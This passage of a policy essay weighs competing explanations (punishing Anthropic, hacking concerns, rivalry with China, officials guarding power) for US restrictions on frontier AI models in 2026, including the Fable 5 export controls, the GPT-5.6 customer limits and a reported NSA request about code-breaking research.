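The government's treatment of Anthropic in June looks most like discipline. The Defense Department had named the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei had also reportedly refused requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The controls ended after Anthropic made several commitments to the government, which DW reports were conditions for lifting them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked and were not seriously frightened by the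 model.

OpenAI's experience weakens the explanation that officials restricted AI models because they disliked Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request about GPT-5.6 as showing that the government was not singling out Anthropic. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, and it still had to accept a list of approved customers. But officials negotiated with OpenAI before the launch, while they gave Anthropic 90 minutes. They may have been harsher because of the feud, or because Anthropic had already released its model and had refused to withdraw it.

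Concern for the public explains more of the timing, since officials focused on hacking, ran tests, and let both companies release their models within three weeks. That concern fits the details of the June ban less well, because the ban applied only to foreigners. An American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government also left equally dangerous models on sale.

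Rivalry with China clearly explains the chip rule, which restricts Chinese companies but not American ones. It explains the June restrictions less well, because the export controls also took the models away from American companies and from allies who were using them for cyber defense, and the limits on GPT-5.6 delayed an American product. A government that cared only about beating China in AI would have avoided both. Officials may have thought a delay of a few weeks was acceptable if it kept hackers and spies away from the models.

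There is less evidence that officials were protecting their own positions. They restricted models out of concern about hacking, and nothing in the public record suggests that they were worried about persuasion or political organizing. They also let the public use the models again after 19 days, which a ruler who feared losing power to the technology and could monopolize it would have had no reason to do. These models may have been too weak to threaten anyone in office.

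Some of the evidence suggests that officials are protecting their own power. The June order gives the government the first look at new models and a say in who gets access next, and Lutnick could remove any user from the Mythos 5 list. The Pentagon also wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI for surveillance and war, while other officials wanted more limits on everyone else's use. The Ottoman sultans are said to have acted similarly when they welcomed guns and restricted printing. A future president who feared superintelligence could use the new powers over access, even if the officials who created them were thinking about hackers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about who may use the strongest models are moving from open politics into national security.

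The framework's secrecy is harder to interpret. Officials have good reason to hide their hacking tests, because developers could train models to do well on them without making the models safer. But Protect Democracy also asked which companies take part and what law the government relies on, and neither answer would help a hacker. Officials might withhold both to keep their freedom of action, or because they fear a lawsuit, since Just Security expects courts to reject a compulsory permit system without a statute. In either case they would be protecting newly acquired power, which is different from fearing that AI will take away the power they already had.

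The NSA's reported request is the clearest case of an agency with its own position at stake. The agency would benefit from being the only one to learn of a new way to break codes, and it still has the same reason to fear better codes as it did in the 1970s. Limiting the research to a small team that works with the agency would help it in both cases, but would also give banks and hospitals time to replace weak encryption before criminals could break it.

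The NSA's public behavior supports the more generous explanation. The agency issued a warning about encryption the same week the request became public, and the *Financial Times* linked that warning to the companies' unpublished discoveries. An agency that mainly wanted to keep a secret advantage would have stayed quiet, because a public warning also gives foreign governments a reason to replace the codes the agency hopes to read.
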